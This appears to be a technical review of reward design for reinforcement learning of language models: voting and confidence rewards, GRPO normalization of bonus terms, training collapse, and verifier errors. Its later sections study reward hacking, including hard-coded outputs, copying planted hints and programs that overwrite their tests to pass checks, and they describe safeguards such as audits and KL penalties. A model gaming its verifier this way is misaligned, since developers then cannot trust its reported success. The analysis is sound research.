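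The shape of the length term matters more than its exact formula. Replacing the curves with straight lines gave similar results, and so did preferred lengths from 40% to 80% of the maximum. At 10%, responses kept shrinking. When the preferred length was the maximum, responses quickly grew until they were cut off at the limit. Pradipta's models had a similar incentive and also wrote long responses with little content.

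To test whether the clip caused the gains, Xin and colleagues made one update per batch and then removed the clip. The average for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was still 55.0%. This shows that a format-and-length reward can work without clipping, but it does not settle the argument over random rewards, because a format reward carries information. The reward is higher for finished solutions than for unfinished ones, which have no answer to mark correct.

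All four models in the table had specialized training in math, but at first they could not reliably present what they could do. A model without the underlying skill would gain less from a reward for presentation.

### Letting the policy vote

A majority-vote reward uses more information from the policy. The training program samples several answers to a question, takes the most common one as the label, and rewards the rollouts that match it. Shao and colleagues fixed their labels before training. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method by Zuo and colleagues, instead recalculates the labels from the current policy. It trains on the test questions without using the correct answers.

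Even a wrong label can produce mostly right rewards. Suppose that eight rollouts for the sum of the primes below 20 give 78, 78, 77, 75, 70, 68, 60 and 58. The vote goes to 78, the result of counting 1 as a prime. The two rollouts with 78 wrongly get a reward, and the one with 77 wrongly gets none. The other five are wrong and get nothing, as they should, so five of the eight rewards are right. In general, when the label is wrong, the share of right rewards is

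$$1 - m - c$$

where $m$ is the share of rollouts that give the majority answer and $c$ is the share that give the right one. On a hard question, the answers may be so scattered that the most common one makes up 10% of rollouts and the right one 2%. The label is then wrong, but 88% of the rewards are right.

This accuracy makes the reward look better than it is. In the example, each rollout with 78 has an advantage of +1.73 and the one with 77 has −0.58, so the update still favors the wrong answer. Voting helps on questions where the most common answer is right. If three of eight rollouts are right and no wrong answer appears more than twice, the reward is the same as with an answer key, and training can raise a success rate of 38% to near certainty. If a wrong answer leads, training on that question makes the wrong answer more likely. Voting should therefore suit a policy whose most common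 answer is already right on most questions. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on several model families, it worked well on Qwen models but often gave no gain on others.

The bigger problem appears with longer training. A policy can win every vote by giving the same answer to every question. Once all the rollouts agree, GRPO produces no update, so the reward cannot move the policy away from a wrong consensus. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Shafayat and colleagues in which self-training ended with identical outputs for all inputs. It also cites He and colleagues, who confirmed at a larger scale that rewards from the model itself first help and then harm, and found that the timing of the collapse depended on what the model had learned before.

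Joarder and colleagues saw the same pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems without answers and rewarded each rollout with the share of rollouts that gave the same answer, so minority answers also earned some credit. In the primes example, a rollout that answers 78 earns 0.25 and each of the others earns 0.125. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first but fell to 0.0% within 340 steps. By then, the responses had grown longer and less predictable.

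### Rewarding confidence

Joarder and colleagues also tested self-certainty, a reward that another group had proposed. At each token, it measures how far the policy's probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely, and then averages over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$R_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q, c_{<t})\big)$$

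Here $q$ is the question and $c_{<t}$ is the response so far. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a policy that gives each token a probability of 25% scores 0. The score is 0.43 if one token has 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.08 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. The score does not depend on whether the likely token is correct.

Confidence can be a useful reward at first, because models are often more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. But a model can also raise its score by writing predictable text. When confidence was the only reward, the model's responses shrank to templates of about 100 tokens, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.0%. The reward also discourages words such as "however" and "suppose", which are often hard to predict but tend to mark the points where reasoning changes direction.

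Chen and colleagues' experiments give another reason to doubt that confidence itself improves reasoning. When they trained with random rewards, policies became more confident with clipping and less confident without it, but accuracy could rise in either case. On harder training data, a policy could also become very confident in worse answers.

Training with both signals together lasted longer than training with either alone. Joarder and colleagues normalized agreement and confidence separately, added them, and restrained the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of variety. After 340 steps, the model retained about 89% of its best GSM8K score, close to the result of training with correct answers. Without the restraint, training broke down around step 240. The full method may only delay the breakdown, since neither signal contains any outside information about the answer.

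### The probability of a known answer

For many questions, a developer has a reference answer but no program that can reliably compare it with a response. Joarder and colleagues mention a method by Zhou and colleagues that avoids the comparison by making the reference answer more likely. In its simplest form, such a reward is the probability that the policy gives the reference answer $y^*$ after writing the reasoning $z$:

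$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning equals the success rate it would have under exact matching if it answered many times from that same reasoning. As a reward, this probability has less random variation than a single match, and it can distinguish between eight rollouts that all ended with a wrong answer. If one line of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 20% and another gives it 1%, the first gets more credit. Training also needs no judge that a policy could fool with an empty response.

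The reward still counts only one wording as correct. Suppose the reference is "1/2" and, after sound reasoning, the policy has a 60% chance of writing "0.5", a 35% chance of writing "1/2" and a 5% chance of writing something wrong. It would be right 95% of the time, but the reward is 0.35. Poor reasoning that leads to a guess of "1/2" 40% of the time would earn a higher reward. For short answers, the policy may learn the notation of the answer key. Longer answers have many valid wordings, and reasoning that leads naturally to a different one earns little reward.

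Longer references also make the score less reliable, because the probability of the whole text is the product of its token probabilities, and one unlikely token can make that product very small. If 19 tokens have a probability of 95% each and one has 1%, the product is about 0.004. Averaging the token probabilities instead gives 0.90, so one unusual word has little effect on the reward. But the average also hardly falls when the unlikely token is the number on which the answer depends, and both methods still require a correct reference.

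### A few outside checks

If a developer can check only some answers, one option is to check the majority answer to each question. *JURY-RL* does this with Lean. With eight rollouts per question, this takes one verdict instead of as many as eight. In the primes example, no sound proof could show that the answer is 78. If the training program withholds the reward when the proof fails, the group produces no update, which is better than an update towards 78. The rollout with 77 still gets no credit, because the check covers only the majority answer. A proof can also fail because it was too hard to find or because the formal statement was wrong, so some right answers lose their reward as well.

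Another option is to obtain correct labels for some of the questions. A split vote is an obvious sign of a doubtful label, but the majority answer can also be wrong when most rollouts agree. If seven of eight rollouts give 78 and one gives 77, the one with 77 gets an advantage of −2.65 even if 77 is correct. Some of the correct labels therefore need to go to questions on which most rollouts agree.

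Egashira and colleagues' runs with a perfect verifier on one step in ten suggest that occasional checks can help a lot. The checks helped because the faulty verifier's rewards became uniform and stopped affecting the update. Voting also produces uniform rewards once the policy's answers all agree, so occasional checks might help there too. But they have to begin early, because if the policy already gives the same wrong answer in all eight rollouts, an accurate verifier gives all of them zero and GRPO again has nothing to learn from.

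## Why do extra reward terms make training unstable?

Developers often add a bonus for format, length or progress to an accuracy reward and give the bonus a low weight to keep it secondary. Under GRPO, a low weight does not guarantee this, because the algorithm divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation.

### A small bonus at full strength

Suppose that all four rollouts for a problem are wrong and that one of them earns a bonus of 0.01. The mean reward is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so this rollout has an advantage of 0.0075/0.00433 = +1.73, and the other three have −0.58. A bonus of 1 would produce the same advantages, because the mean and the standard deviation would both be 100 times as large. When rollouts differ only in a bonus $b_i$ with weight $w$, the weight cancels:

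$$A_i = \frac{w\,b_i - w\,\bar{b}}{w\,\sigma_b} = \frac{b_i-\bar{b}}{\sigma_b}$$

A small bonus causes trouble when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, which is common. With an accuracy reward alone, these groups produce no update, but with the bonus, they produce updates that depend only on the bonus. The bonus has little effect when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If one of the four rollouts is right and one of the wrong ones earns the bonus, the advantage of that wrong rollout changes only from −0.58 to −0.56.

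Developers want this from partial credit on hard problems, as long as the bonus tracks progress. It does harm if the policy can earn the bonus without getting closer to an answer.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO's advantages can also fail to reflect how much better one rollout is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives an example with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The rollouts' advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether their total rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (These values come from dividing by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by G gives −1 and +1.) So when the other rollout earns neither reward, a rollout that earns both gets the same advantage as one that earns only one.

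Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_1)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1)} + \cdots + w_n\,\frac{r_{n,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_n)}$$

It then normalizes these sums over the whole batch. Before that step, totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71. The weights also no longer cancel within a group, so in the all-wrong group above, a bonus with a weight of 0.01 contributes at most 0.017. Batch normalization would enlarge that contribution again only if the other rewards were the same for every response in nearly every group of the batch.

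Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO produces a learning signal when three rollouts each earn a total reward of 1 in different ways. It doesn't do so with two binary rewards of equal weight, because each rollout then earns exactly one of them, so the two normalized terms are opposites and add up to zero.

The researchers first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must call external programs correctly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted responses was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correct formatting by 0.6 points.

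GRPO without the division by the standard deviation did not work here. The smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy, and the share of its responses with the right format fell from 4.7% before training to zero. One likely reason is that the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so the format signal was too weak without the division. Amplifying a small reward term can help when the developer wants the behavior it rewards.

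For the math experiments, the researchers trained three reasoning models for 500 steps on competition problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over the limit in parentheses.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
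| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Under GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept improving. Under GRPO, it began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

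GDPO controlled length better on every benchmark, but its accuracy gain over GRPO is less consistent than the paper suggests. Across five benchmarks and the two larger models, GDPO was more accurate in five comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. The experiments also don't establish that the identical advantages caused the late decline. Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantages each method can produce, but a higher count does not mean a better signal, since random numbers would also be distinct.

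### Why easy rewards win

A model can shorten its answers almost at once, while learning to solve harder problems takes much longer. On problems it fails anyway, shortening the answer loses no accuracy reward. Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On AIME, the share of overlong responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at those weights, and rose clearly only at 0.25.

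Weights canceling out cannot fully explain this, because GDPO applies its weights after normalizing and was almost as insensitive to them. A lower weight also only slows an easy improvement, and the policy had plenty of time to make it in 500 steps.

In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) train models to identify things like aircraft types and flower species. They normalize rewards separately for a related reason, arguing that the format reward saturates early and then dominates the total. A reward has no effect on the update when every rollout earns it, but it can dominate the update when a few rollouts still miss it, and separate normalization may make this worse.

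Suppose a group contains three short correct answers, one correct answer over the length limit, and four short wrong answers. Seven of the eight rollouts earn the length reward, so the one that misses it falls well below the group's average for that reward. The table shows the advantages when the rewards are weighted equally, before GDPO normalizes them over the batch. In the last two columns, a rollout earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct.

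| Rollout | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional length reward | GDPO, conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | +1.29 | +1.38 | +1.21 | +2.29 |
| Right but too long | −0.77 | −1.65 | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| Wrong and short | −0.77 | −0.62 | −0.94 | −1.77 |

With an unconditional length reward, GRPO discourages the long right answer as much as a wrong one, and GDPO discourages it more than twice as much. Making the length reward conditional on correctness ranks every right answer above every wrong one. It also stops a group of wrong answers from producing an update towards shorter ones, since none can earn the length reward.

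The conditional reward mostly prevented the drop in correctness early in the 7-billion-parameter model's training. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, although 12.3% of responses now exceeded the length limit. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. The reward weights also began to work as intended, since lowering the weight of the conditional length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

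### The dark room

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, describes a much more severe collapse caused by a small bonus. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. Success earned a reward of 10 and failure earned 0. Because success is rare early on, Wang added a reward at every step for predicting what the agent would observe next. If $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, between 0 and 1, this reward is

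$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the increases and decreases add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which cannot exceed λ. With λ at 0.1, an agent can gain at most 0.1 per episode from its predictions, or 1% of the reward for success.

Every ALFWorld run that kept this reward and GRPO's usual normalization collapsed. At the end, the agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to a puzzle about theories that say minds try to minimize surprise. These theories seem to imply that people should want to sit in a dark room.

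Reducing the weight did not help. The 4-billion-parameter model collapsed with λ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and its largest advantages in all-fail groups were between 7 and 9 each time. These advantages can be far above 1.73, the limit for four values, because Wang's training program normalizes all the steps of four episodes together. That can be up to 200 values, for which the limit is about 14. Training also collapsed with larger groups of 8 and 16 episodes.

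Wang then changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average success over the last six evaluations, with one run per version.

| Reward and normalization | Success |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, usual normalization | 49.5% |
| With prediction reward, usual normalization | 1.0% |
| With prediction reward, leaving out all-fail groups | 39.6% |
| With prediction reward, normalizing each reward separately | 31.2% |
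| With prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Task reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| With a random reward of the same spread, usual normalization | 23.4% |

Without the division, the prediction reward neither helped nor hurt. Normalizing each reward separately, as in GDPO, prevented the collapse but left success well below the baseline. This fits the arithmetic, since separate normalization still scales a small reward up to a limit, but no further. The random reward greatly reduced success but did not drive it to zero, probably because the policy could not learn to control that reward.

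Collapsed agents did not recover. Once every attempt fails and every prediction is perfect, each reward is the same for every rollout. In one run, Wang reduced λ to zero after the decline had begun, and in another he removed the division after the collapse, but success stayed at or near zero. Phasing out the prediction reward before the decline began kept success at 40.1%.

Wang also taught the 4-billion-parameter model to predict its observations with an ordinary supervised loss, outside the reward. Success averaged 60.9% over three runs, but runs with shuffled observations or random words as targets averaged 66.2%, so the gain did not depend on correct predictions. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with the correct targets collapsed, although this loss never passes through GRPO's normalization. Moving a signal out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee stability either.

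### Which assumption of reward shaping fails?

The prediction reward looks safe because it resembles potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a developer can add a reward of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ without changing which policy is best. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 0 at the end of an episode. The added rewards then sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever the agent does. A robot that earns a bonus for approaching a door pays it back when it walks away, so it gains nothing by pacing back and forth.

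The guarantee does not apply to Wang's experiments because its proof assumes that the potential depends only on the state. In those experiments, the potential depends on the policy's own predictions, so the policy can raise it without changing anything in the house.

This failed assumption alone doesn't explain the collapse, because the same reward was harmless without division by the standard deviation. The theorem covers the total reward over an episode, while Wang's program normalizes the rewards of individual steps. A step that raises the potential can therefore get a large advantage even if a later step lowers the potential again. The random reward in the table used potentials that the policy could not influence, but still cut the success rate by more than half. A potential that depends only on the state might also be unsafe with this kind of normalization.

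### Rewards for short answers

Length differs between almost any two responses, so a continuous length reward can produce an update even when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested such rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B on math problems for 1,200 steps, with groups of 16 rollouts. A right answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. In some runs, the reward for a wrong answer also depended on its length, weighted by β. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens on average.

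| Weight β of the length term for wrong answers | Accuracy after training | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers makes training collapse, however small the penalty's weight. When every answer in a group is wrong, normalization cancels the weight, and the update favors the shortest answer. They also claim that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more similar, but their formula gives −1 and +1 for any two different lengths. The problem is instead that the pressure to shorten wrong answers doesn't weaken as their lengths converge. Two wrong answers with 500 and 501 tokens produce the same advantages as two with 500 and 5,000.

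The runs in the table are weak evidence for this explanation. The paper gives the length term for wrong answers as

$$-\beta\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer and $L$ is the maximum. This is −β for an empty answer and 0 for the longest possible one, so it favors *long* wrong answers. If the training code used this formula, the term pushed against the collapse that the paper blames on it. All five runs shared the same bonus for short right answers, and that bonus was enough to cause a collapse in one of the two runs without the extra term.

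Another run supports the conclusion better. It reduced the reward for every answer by up to 0.3 in proportion to the answer's length, which does favor short wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 68.0%, and responses were only 561 tokens long. Overall, Lee and colleagues count a collapse in all eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in one of the six cases without one.

Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right removes the pressure to shorten solutions in groups where every answer is wrong, but not in groups where every answer is right. In those groups, the rollouts' rewards differ only in the brevity bonus, and GRPO's normalization scales these small differences up until they affect training as much as differences in correctness would. The policy keeps shortening its solutions until some of them fail.

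ACOER, a method proposed by Lee and colleagues, also gives the bonus only to right answers. It compares their length with a moving average for recent right answers and lowers the weight of the bonus when accuracy drops. The trained model solved 88.4% of MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens on average, but its accuracy on level 5 problems, the hardest, fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The adjustable weight can only help in groups with both right and wrong answers, because it cancels out when all are right. Lee and colleagues tested the method on only one small model.

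Rewards with a fixed length limit were more stable than continuous ones in the paper's comparison. The paper attributes this to the reward having zero slope almost everywhere, but GRPO never uses that slope, only the rewards of the sampled responses. A simpler explanation is that once all responses are within the limit, they get the same length reward and the pressure to shorten them stops, whereas a continuous reward always favors an even shorter answer.

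### Penalties for unfinished answers

Even without a length reward, training programs cut off responses at some maximum length. A response that has not reached an answer by then earns no accuracy reward, and some recipes, such as *Tülu 3*, also subtract a penalty. *DAPO* treats penalties on truncated answers as reward noise, because the reasoning may have been sound until the cutoff.

Suppose three rollouts are right and earn a reward of 1, four are wrong and earn 0, and one is cut off 200 tokens before it would have reached the right answer. If the unfinished response gets a reward of −1, its advantage is −1.89, while each wrong answer has −0.38. The update therefore discourages the unfinished solution five times as strongly as a wrong one. Because this error depends on length, it consistently teaches the policy to avoid long solutions. Leaving truncated responses out of the update avoids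 this problem, but then the update does not discourage rambling.

### Noisy scores and diversity bonuses

A detailed score can cause similar problems even when it is the only reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as true quality plus random noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. The standard deviation within a group is then

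$$\sigma_r \approx \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. If eight responses are equally good, $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ is zero and only the noise is left. Suppose that four of them score 0.05 too high and four score 0.05 too low. After the division, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half of them were right and half wrong.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general requests with scores from a preference model. Leaving out the division raised its win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard. It made little difference on math with a binary reward, but in the tool-calling experiment it prevented the model from learning the format. Whether to divide therefore depends on what causes the small differences between rollouts, because dividing does harm if the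 cause is mostly noise.

Li and colleagues also wanted more varied responses, so they multiplied each quality score by the share of other responses in the group with a different meaning. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that GRPO handles such rewards badly for another reason. Two different responses to the same prompt earn the same diversity bonus, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. For an added bonus that compares responses in pairs, the share of its proper weight that remains in a group of $K$ is

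$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

This is zero for two responses, one third for four and three sevenths for eight, and it never reaches one half. The small format bonus has far too much influence, and the diversity bonus has too little.

Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the range of human answers to opinion questions. With GRPO and two samples per question, the model settled on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it causes in the group's average reward, and it lowered the error to 0.08.

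The two papers report different results for rewards that multiply quality by diversity. Models trained with GRPO lost diversity in all of Gao and colleagues' runs with such a reward. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which used eight responses per prompt, the model gave slightly more distinct answers after training than before. The two groups trained different models, which may explain the difference.

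### Instability without a faulty reward

Some training runs fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the reward. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, studied this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and update the model with another. Both use the same parameters, but small numerical differences give the tokens slightly different probabilities. For each token, the paper compares them:

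$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(\text{token})}$$

The ratio should be 1, and the mismatch is the standard deviation of the ratio over all tokens in a step. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on math, the mismatch nearly doubled during training, from 0.0142 to 0.0266. A purely technical difference should stay about the same.

Dong and colleagues attribute the mismatch's growth to updates that give some tokens too much or too little weight, which they call token-level credit misalignment. The mismatch distorts these weights, and correcting for it slowed the growth. GRPO's clipping also distorts them by removing individual tokens from the update. Tighter clipping made the mismatch grow faster, while GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses, avoided the abnormal growth.

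To test the cause directly, the researchers started from the stable GSPO setup and increased the weight of tokens with a probability below 10%. An increase of only 20% brought the growth back, and as the mismatch grew, the model's performance declined irreversibly. Random changes to the weights that averaged zero did not have this effect, so a consistent bias did more harm than noise, as it does with errors in a reward.

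These runs all used the same reward, so the verifier was not the reason some were stable and others were not, and an accurate verifier would not have prevented the decline. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data also reportedly did not stop a collapse, because a larger mismatch distorts the weights further, which in turn increases the mismatch.

Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, seem much less vulnerable. In a 7-billion-parameter dense model, the mismatch rose only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 over the same number of updates. That model was smaller and trained on different problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture. Dong and colleagues suggest that the mismatch grows faster in mixture-of-experts models because the two programs can send the same token to different experts.

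## Which safeguards work when a proxy cannot be avoided?

Training reward rises both when a policy gets better at the task and when it exploits its verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method can reliably tell these cases apart without outside information about correctness. Safeguards therefore differ mainly in where they get that information.

### When the hacked share grows

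Moya and colleagues sort responses into three groups. Correct responses do what the task asks, hacks pass the verifier without doing so, and the verifier rejects the rest. The analysis assumes that there are no false negatives, so every correct response passes. If $p$ is the share of responses that pass and $q$ is the share of passing responses that are hacks, the true success rate is

$$p_G = p\,(1-q)$$

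Suppose that $p$ rises from 40% to 80% during training while $q$ rises from 10% to 60%. The reward doubles, but the true success rate falls from 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% to 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%.

To find out when $q$ grows, the paper treats training as a smooth climb along the gradient of the reward. Let $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ be the average directions in parameter space that make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely. The hacked share grows exactly when

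$$(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term, leakage, is positive when a change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct responses. For example, learning to write code that runs helps both real solutions and hard-coded answers pass, and may help the hard-coded answers more. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the passing responses, so a larger share tends to push the model more strongly towards hacks.

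The test of this condition used a contextual bandit, a simple problem in which the policy chooses one of 48 fixed responses to each prompt. At the start of training, two-thirds of the policy's choices passed. The table shows both terms at that point for three initial hacked shares.

| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | True success rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
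| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fell |

In the middle case, the hacked share grew from the start, but at first the pass rate rose fast enough to make up for it. When the hacked share started at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected responses made the true success rate fall early, fall late or keep rising. A verifier's initial error rate therefore doesn't determine the outcome, which fits what Egashira and colleagues found with planted errors.

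### What the training log cannot show

The response that counts 1 as a prime, makes a mistake in the addition and still reaches 77 is a hack to a developer who wants valid reasoning, but not to one who wants only the right answer. If both developers train the same model with the same answer checker and random seed, they get the same responses, rewards and updates. Any alarm computed from the training log will therefore go off for both developers or for neither.

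Knowing that some passing responses are hacks isn't enough to identify them. However the passing responses are labeled as correct or hacks, swapping the two labels fits the log equally well, so an update that makes hacks rarer under the original labels makes correct responses rarer under the swapped ones. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method using only the log can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. Cai and colleagues use known error rates to correct updates, but those rates don't identify the wrong responses either.

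This limits what can be guaranteed, but many monitors may still work in practice. A developer who has read the task can rule out the reverse division, which would count a program that overwrites its tests as correct and an honest solution as a hack. The check by Helff and colleagues also uses knowledge of the task. It renames the trains in a puzzle, because a real rule still works under new names.

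### Correcting the update with audits

A trusted check of some of the passing responses, or audit, also provides outside information. Moya and colleagues use it to correct the update. They first compute the direction that makes the audited hacks less likely. They then remove the part of this direction that lies along the reward gradient, so that the correction does not change how fast the pass rate grows at that moment. Because every passing response is either correct or a hack, any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses. If $g$ is the reward gradient, $p_{\text{audited}}$ is the probability of the audited hacks and $P_\perp$ removes the part along $g$, the update follows

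$$g - \lambda\,P_\perp \nabla p_{\text{audited}}$$

The correction reduces hacks only if it is stronger than the verifier's push towards them. The audited hacks must also be similar enough to the others that discouraging them also discourages the rest, and this must remain true as the policy changes. The audit labels must be correct, and the formal guarantee assumes exact gradients and very small steps. If the developer audits a random quarter of the passing responses and counts each audited hack four times, the correction is right on average but noisier.

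In a bandit experiment with a small neural network as the policy, the correction made hacks rarer and correct responses more common. Without the projection $P_\perp$, both hacks and correct responses became rarer at first.

The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of its responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every passing response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

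Auditing every passing response amounts to having an accurate verifier, so the result from auditing a quarter of them is more useful. If the training program had only withheld the reward from audited hacks, a hack would still have earned it three times out of four. But the test favored the method, because there was one obvious hack and it was as common as correct responses in the fine-tuning data. Audits take longer to find rare exploits. With 64 audits per step, an exploit that makes up 1% of passing responses turns up in $1-0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$ of steps. One that makes up 1 in 20,000 turns up about once in 300 steps, though it becomes easier to find if training makes it more common.

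### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model needs no audits. Moya and colleagues work out how much protection it gives. Let β be the weight of the penalty and $p_0$ the initial pass rate. If training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, the distance $K$ from the reference model (the KL divergence) and the change in the probability of hacks satisfy

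$$K \le \frac{1-p_0}{\beta}, \qquad |\Delta p_H| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

Suppose that 20% of responses pass at the start and the developer wants to guarantee that hacks increase by at most 10 percentage points. Then $K$ can be at most 0.02, which requires a β of at least 0.8/0.02 = 40. Correct responses could then also increase by at most 10 points. With a β of 0.001, the bound is 2,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because no probability can change by more than 100 points.

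The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. It is most useful when the starting model rarely hacks and needs little improvement. Once the policy is more accurate than the reference model, the penalty also pulls it back towards the reference model's mistakes. Rad and colleagues showed that, with the penalty, verifier noise that would otherwise only slow learning can also lower final accuracy.

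Gradient regularization favors policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. This has reduced reward hacking on some tasks, but it cannot guarantee a reduction because it uses no information about correctness. If a verifier accepts every response, for example, the reward is constant and the regularization penalty has no effect, however many responses are wrong. In the neural bandit experiment, hacks became more common despite gradient regularization.

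### Keeping the verifier in charge

A proxy does less harm if it cannot override an accurate check. Giving a length bonus only to correct answers follows this principle, and two methods extend it to learned reward models.

HERO, a method from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, uses a rule-based verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones and a reward model to rank the responses within each set. Let $m$ be the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest-scoring response in the set to 1 for the highest. The reward is

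$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,m & \text{if the verifier rejects the response} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta\,m & \text{if it accepts the response} \end{cases}$$

β sets the range of rewards for accepted responses. When α and β are both 0.05, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05.

Qwen3-4B-Base was briefly fine-tuned, then trained on 2,000 math problems. In one set of runs, a program could easily check the answers, and in another it could not. The table shows average accuracy on four easy-to-check tests and two hard-to-check ones, which GPT-4o graded.

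| Training problems and reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check, reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check, verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check, HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
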